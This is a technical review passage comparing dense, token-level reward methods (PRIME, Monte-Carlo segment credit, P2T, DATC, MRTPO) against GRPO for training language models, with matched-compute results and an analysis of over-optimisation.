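The running total of r scores an unfinished solution. It equals β times the log of the average of exp(R / β) over all the ways the reference model might finish, so it is a forecast of R that gives more weight to high-reward endings. This identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. Better evidence comes from MATH, where the method used less than 1/38 of the training data and still beat a process reward model in the style of Math-Shepherd,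 which gets its step labels by sampling continuations.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, a method that uses this reward in reinforcement learning. The policy writes solutions, a program checks the answers, and the reward model keeps learning from the results. These checks cost almost nothing, so PRIME avoids paying for the new human rankings that retraining a scorer such as PGG-RM can involve. PRIME improved average results by 15.1% over the supervised model it started from. That figure includes the benefit of reinforcement learning itself, so it doesn't measure the effect of the token rewards alone.

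Wu, Tan and colleagues compare PRIME with GRPO, using the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and the same data. Over four mathematics tests and two programming tests, GRPO averaged 33.5 and PRIME 36.0. PRIME did better on all four mathematics tests but worse on both programming tests. SPRO, which uses the log-ratio between the policy itself and the reference model instead of a separate reward model, averaged 38.4.

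### Scoring a partial solution by finishing it

A more direct way to judge a partial solution is to have the policy finish it several times and count the right answers. Singh and colleagues make this Monte-Carlo reward the main test case of *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (November 2026). They cut each solution into six segments at five fixed positions and sample up to four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the value of the text before the cut. Each segment's credit is the value at its end minus the value at its start, and training adds this credit to the GRPO advantage.

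Suppose three of four continuations succeed from the start of a segment, but only one of four succeeds from its end. The segment's credit is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. If the segment is in one of the six wrong solutions from the earlier example, each of its tokens gets −0.58 − 0.5 = −1.08. If another segment of the same solution raised the success rate from 0.5 to 0.75, each of its tokens gets −0.58 + 0.25 = −0.33.

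Nikulkov's TCRM is designed to predict a similar average outcome for each prefix. Sampling measures it directly, so there is no trained reward model that could go out of date or misjudge new wording. However, with five cuts per solution and four continuations from each cut, averaging about half a solution in length, sampling adds about ten solutions' worth of text for every solution. This extra text is ten elevenths of the total, which matches the 91% of generated tokens that Singh and colleagues measured.

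### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal hours

In their matched-compute studies, Singh and colleagues carried out 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, four from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family. They tried dense rewards only on the Qwen models. They gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, counting discarded continuations, and also recorded GPU-hours for every stage of training. Runs within a comparison used the same random seeds, training problems and test problems.

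They also preregistered each study, writing down the hypotheses, the main comparisons and how small a difference would count as no difference. The plans are in the project's own files, not a public registry, so outsiders have to rely on file dates. Of the 34 plans, 27 were last changed before the main runs began, and six of the other seven had only their comments changed after that.

The first study used Qwen2.5-1.5B and five seeds. The Monte-Carlo reward led GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after equal numbers of updates. After equal numbers of tokens, it was 14.3 points behind because it had made 50 updates and GRPO had made 584. A second study repeated the comparison on twelve new seeds and added versions with fewer continuations. The table gives each version's lead over GRPO in percentage points.

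| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The preregistered plans didn't include the comparisons at equal updates and equal training time, but the deficit at equal time appeared in every seed. It is smaller than the deficit at equal tokens because continuations take little time per token. The GPU generates them in large batches and never trains on them. For the same number of tokens, training took 0.14 hours with four continuations and 0.43 hours with GRPO alone.

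A single continuation per cut gives nearly as good an update as four, with much less text to generate. Random variation between continuations accounts for only about 4% of the size of the four-continuation update (in mean square).

Part of the 14-point gap comes from a strict length limit. These runs cut solutions off at 380 tokens, and at the start about three quarters of solutions exceeded this limit. Learning to finish within it was a large part of the task, and that takes many updates. By the end, 22% of GRPO's solutions ran over, against 67% with four continuations. With a limit of 768 tokens, which cut off only 20% of the initial solutions, the gap at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points.

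The fairest test used this longer limit and gave the dense-reward runs the same training time as GRPO. This time the comparison was preregistered, with eight seeds per method. The reward with four continuations trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. With one continuation the deficit was 1.1 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.8 to a gain of 0.5, so the result is inconclusive. A version modelled on VinePPO, which uses the value changes alone as the advantages and takes four optimiser steps per batch, also trailed by 1.1 points. Training on the continuations instead of discarding them left the policy 5.2 points behind because the extra updates took so long.

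### How far the negative result reaches

One change, choosing better problems, did improve accuracy under the same protocol. A simple predictor picked problems that the policy was likely to solve about half the time, which avoids groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. At equal training time, accuracy rose by 1.0 point on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.5 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. But GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the improved method, so any small gain over an untuned baseline should be treated with caution.

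Using the same learning rate for every method may also have hurt the dense rewards, because training with the four-continuation reward took about a twelfth as many updates as GRPO. In a pilot with three seeds, taking four optimiser steps per batch raised accuracy by 7.7 points with that reward and lowered it by 5.9 with GRPO. Singh and colleagues also adapted the published methods to their set-up. The original VinePPO samples nine continuations at every reasoning step, and its developers report that it reaches PPO's best accuracy up to three times faster.

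The solutions are very short by current standards. Longer solutions wouldn't change the share of text that five cuts require, but they would make GRPO's equal credit for every token less precise, so a dense reward might help more. Nearly all the evidence comes from MATH problems with numeric answers. The one comparison on GSM8K, with three seeds, gave a similar deficit of 9.8 points.

The heavy computation is in sampling. A trained token-level reward model such as Q-RM scores a whole solution in one pass, but it requires training and running a second network. Q-RM's reported speedups count only training samples, so nobody knows how it would perform with equal compute.

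The closest thing to a trained scorer in the matched comparisons is a small critic, a regression that predicts success from the policy's internal representation. Singh and colleagues refitted it at every iteration on earlier solutions. At equal tokens, accuracy was 0.4 points below GRPO when they credited each segment with the change in predicted success, and 0.7 points above when they subtracted the prediction from the final reward. But fitting and running the critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal time the two versions trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points. The critic was also a weak predictor, explaining only about a quarter of the variation in the value of partial solutions at the start of training. A better critic might improve accuracy enough to make up for the extra training time.

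### A PRIME-style reward without PRIME's reward model

GRPO can only raise or lower the probability of whole solutions. Singh and colleagues therefore isolated the part of a dense reward's update that no weighting of whole solutions could produce. They measured the cosine between this part and an estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

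In the strictest test, the Monte-Carlo reward had an average cosine of 0.84. When the researchers shuffled its credit within each solution, the cosine fell to −0.01 ± 0.06. An implicit reward "in the style of PRIME" had a cosine of −0.01 ± 0.08, so its update had no measurable connection with accuracy. Accuracy also fell a lot in three training runs with an implicit reward of this kind.

This is weak evidence about PRIME itself. PRIME trains a reward model on right and wrong answers and compares it with the reference model. Singh and colleagues trained no reward model and used the current policy in its place. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the log-ratio between the two is zero for every token, and afterwards it reflects whatever training has changed so far. The probe runs lasted only 12 iterations, which gave the policy little time to change in a useful direction.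 SPRO uses a similar ratio and did well in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, so even the version without a reward model may work under other conditions.

### The right direction and a worse policy

The gradient tests were part of a separate study, outside the 1,668 runs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 32 iterations with a higher learning rate and compared methods after equal numbers of iterations rather than at equal cost. They centred the Monte-Carlo credit on zero within each solution, rescaled it and multiplied it by a weight before adding it to the GRPO advantage. With weights of 1 or less, accuracy was within 3 points of GRPO's. With a weight of 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points lower than GRPO's.

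In one closely tracked, heavily weighted run, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the reward stayed closely aligned with the estimated best direction (cosine never below 0.969). The policy drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as in a lightly weighted run. Its next-token predictions also became much less certain, with entropy rising from 0.21 to 0.58.

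The cosine describes only a small step from the current policy, not how large a step is safe or whether many such steps lead to a good policy. At a weight of 5, the segment credit easily outweighs the signal from the answer's correctness. For example, in a wrong solution with an advantage of −0.58, training reinforces every segment with a rescaled credit above 0.12.

Singh and colleagues describe the rising entropy and drift as consistent with over-optimisation, in which optimising a policy too strongly for a score lowers its real quality. Usually, the policy finds text that a reward model scores too highly. Here the growing uncertainty looks more like damage from excessive updates. The reference direction was also imperfect. It came from similar continuations, limited to 200 tokens, so a high cosine partly reflects agreement between two samples of the same kind of measurement. Still, with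 a weight of 4, the genuine Monte-Carlo credit ended 7.4 points below a shuffled version, so consistent credit can do more damage than noise when its weight is too high.

A pilot with a trained process reward model did worse. The team used scores from the frozen Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in GRPO, first in place of the answer check and then alongside it. In both cases accuracy fell to about 4%, compared with 41% for ordinary GRPO. Without the answer check, the policy also almost stopped putting its final answers in the required box. When the team used the scores only as a baseline to subtract from the final reward, accuracy stayed within 2 points of GRPO's. There were only three seeds, but the result shows that adding an answer check doesn't always stop a policy from over-optimising a process reward.

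### Attribution from a process reward model

Several recent methods use existing models to assign credit to individual tokens. Processing a finished response again takes much less compute than sampling new continuations, so these methods avoid the most compute-intensive part of the Monte-Carlo reward.

The attribution method of Wu and colleagues, called P2T and updated in October 2026, starts from a process reward model that scores each step. Replacing each token in turn with a blank one would measure its influence on that score but take too long, so they estimate all the influences from one forward and one backward pass:

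influence ≈ (gradient of the step's score with respect to the token's embedding) · (token's embedding − blank token's embedding)

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input. Each token then gets

reward = S × (1 + η × w)

where S is the step's score, w is the token's share of the total influence in the step, ignoring signs, and η is 0.5. Training adds this reward to the GRPO advantage. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

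| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

These gains are much larger than any in the matched-compute study, and P2T needs no trained token-level reward model. It does need a good process reward model, which has to be trained first. The comparison used the same training settings for both methods but did not match compute, and P2T uses more per step because it also runs a 7-billion-parameter reward model forwards and backwards. In one run, P2T reached GRPO's best score in a quarter to a third of the steps, so it could use a fair amount of extra compute per step without using more in total.

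The gain from dividing credit within steps is hard to explain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving every token its step's score raised accuracy from 48.0 to 50.6, and dividing credit within steps raised it to 53.8. But with η at 0.5, a token with a tenth of the influence in its step gets a reward only 5% larger than the step's score, S. The method also ignores the sign of each token's influence, which is odd because a token that improved the score of a bad step can receive one of the heaviest penalties. However, a version that kept the signs had a lower accuracy of 52.6.

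P2T also worked with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reaching 52.4. The same process reward model led to collapse in the pilot by Singh and colleagues. The two studies used different policies, training settings and ways of including the scores in the update, so a process reward model's usefulness seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training setup.

### Gradients of a response-level reward model

DATC, the method in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (October 2026), needs only a frozen response-level reward model. P2T estimates the effect of removing a token, but Hu and colleagues argue that training instead shifts probability between a token and its alternatives. They therefore estimate whether that shift would raise the reward.

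Let p(b) be the policy's probability for a candidate token b, and let C(b) be the estimated gain in reward from using b instead of the policy's average choice. For the token a that the policy actually wrote, the credit is, apart from a scaling factor,

d = p(a) × C(a) − sum over all b of p(b)² × C(b)

In the Canberra example, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the gains are +0.4 and −0.6. This gives d = 0.19 if the policy wrote "Canberra" and −0.29 if it wrote "Sydney". A token that the policy was certain to write has a d of about zero because it has no alternatives. DATC gives more weight to tokens with a high d in responses that scored above their group's average, and to tokens with a low d in the other responses. The weights average 1 over each response, and no token's weight exceeded 4 in the main experiments.

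The researchers tested DATC on chat. The table gives win rates without correction for length.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B Base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

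Both methods used the same number of sampled responses, but DATC used 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time. That extra time is too small to explain a 12-point gain on Qwen3-14B Base, but the gains of about one point on the Instruct version might disappear in a comparison at equal GPU time. The reward model and the policy must also share a tokenizer.

On Qwen3-14B Base, shuffling DATC's weights within each response lowered the AlpacaEval score to 32.6, below plain GRPO, so the weights must be assigned to the right tokens. When Hu and colleagues kept the size of the gradients but ignored their direction, the policy collapsed and scored 1.5. They also tested P2T on this chat task, and it scored about the same as GRPO, with 36.4 on AlpacaEval and 29.7 on Arena-Hard. P2T's large gains in mathematics didn't carry over to chat in this experiment.

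### Crediting each reward to what its verifier checks

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (October 2026) deals with tasks that have several automatic checks. For example, a database query may have to follow a format, run without errors and return the right result. If it fails because it uses ">=" instead of ">", ordinary training spreads the penalty over the whole response, including the correctly formatted parts.

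Zhai and colleagues have the policy reread its own response twice. One prompt contains the information behind every check, such as the error message or the correct query, and the other leaves out the information for one check. The more a token's predicted probabilities differ between the two readings, the more relevant it is to that check. The token's weight is

weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (token's relevance / average relevance in the response)

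MRTPO gives a token with five times the average relevance a weight of 3, and a token with no relevance a weight of 0.5. It repeats this for every check and adds up the results. It needs no other model for tokens or for whole responses.

MRTPO was compared on non-mathematical tasks with GDPO, a version of GRPO that normalises each reward separately. On database queries, MRTPO raised average accuracy from 67.3% to 68.6% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.6% to 73.2% with a 7-billion one. On following instructions with many constraints, it gained 1.2 and 0.7 points on average, with gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on a test whose constraints weren't in the training data. On tool calling, it gained between 0.1 and 1.6 points.

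Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but each MRTPO step took 10–20% longer. With MRTPO, the larger query model passed GDPO's final accuracy after 60 of 100 steps, so MRTPO would probably stay ahead on that task if both methods trained for the same amount of time. In tool calling, the smaller model produced the required format in 97% of test cases after 10 steps with MRTPO, compared with 2% with GDPO, but the final results were close.

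Unlike most work on token credit, this study also measures whether the credit goes to the right tokens. If an instruction requires a particular closing phrase, the checker reads only that phrase. In responses from Qwen2.5-7B that met such a requirement, the phrase made up 4.4% of the tokens and received 39.6% of the relevance. Across all satisfied constraints, the relevant passages made up about a tenth of the tokens and received 27.6% of the relevance, so most of the relevance still went to other tokens. Shuffling the weights removed the gain on database queries. The method also works only if information about each check fits into a prompt and changes what the policy predicts, so a reward for something like length still has to be spread evenly across tokens.
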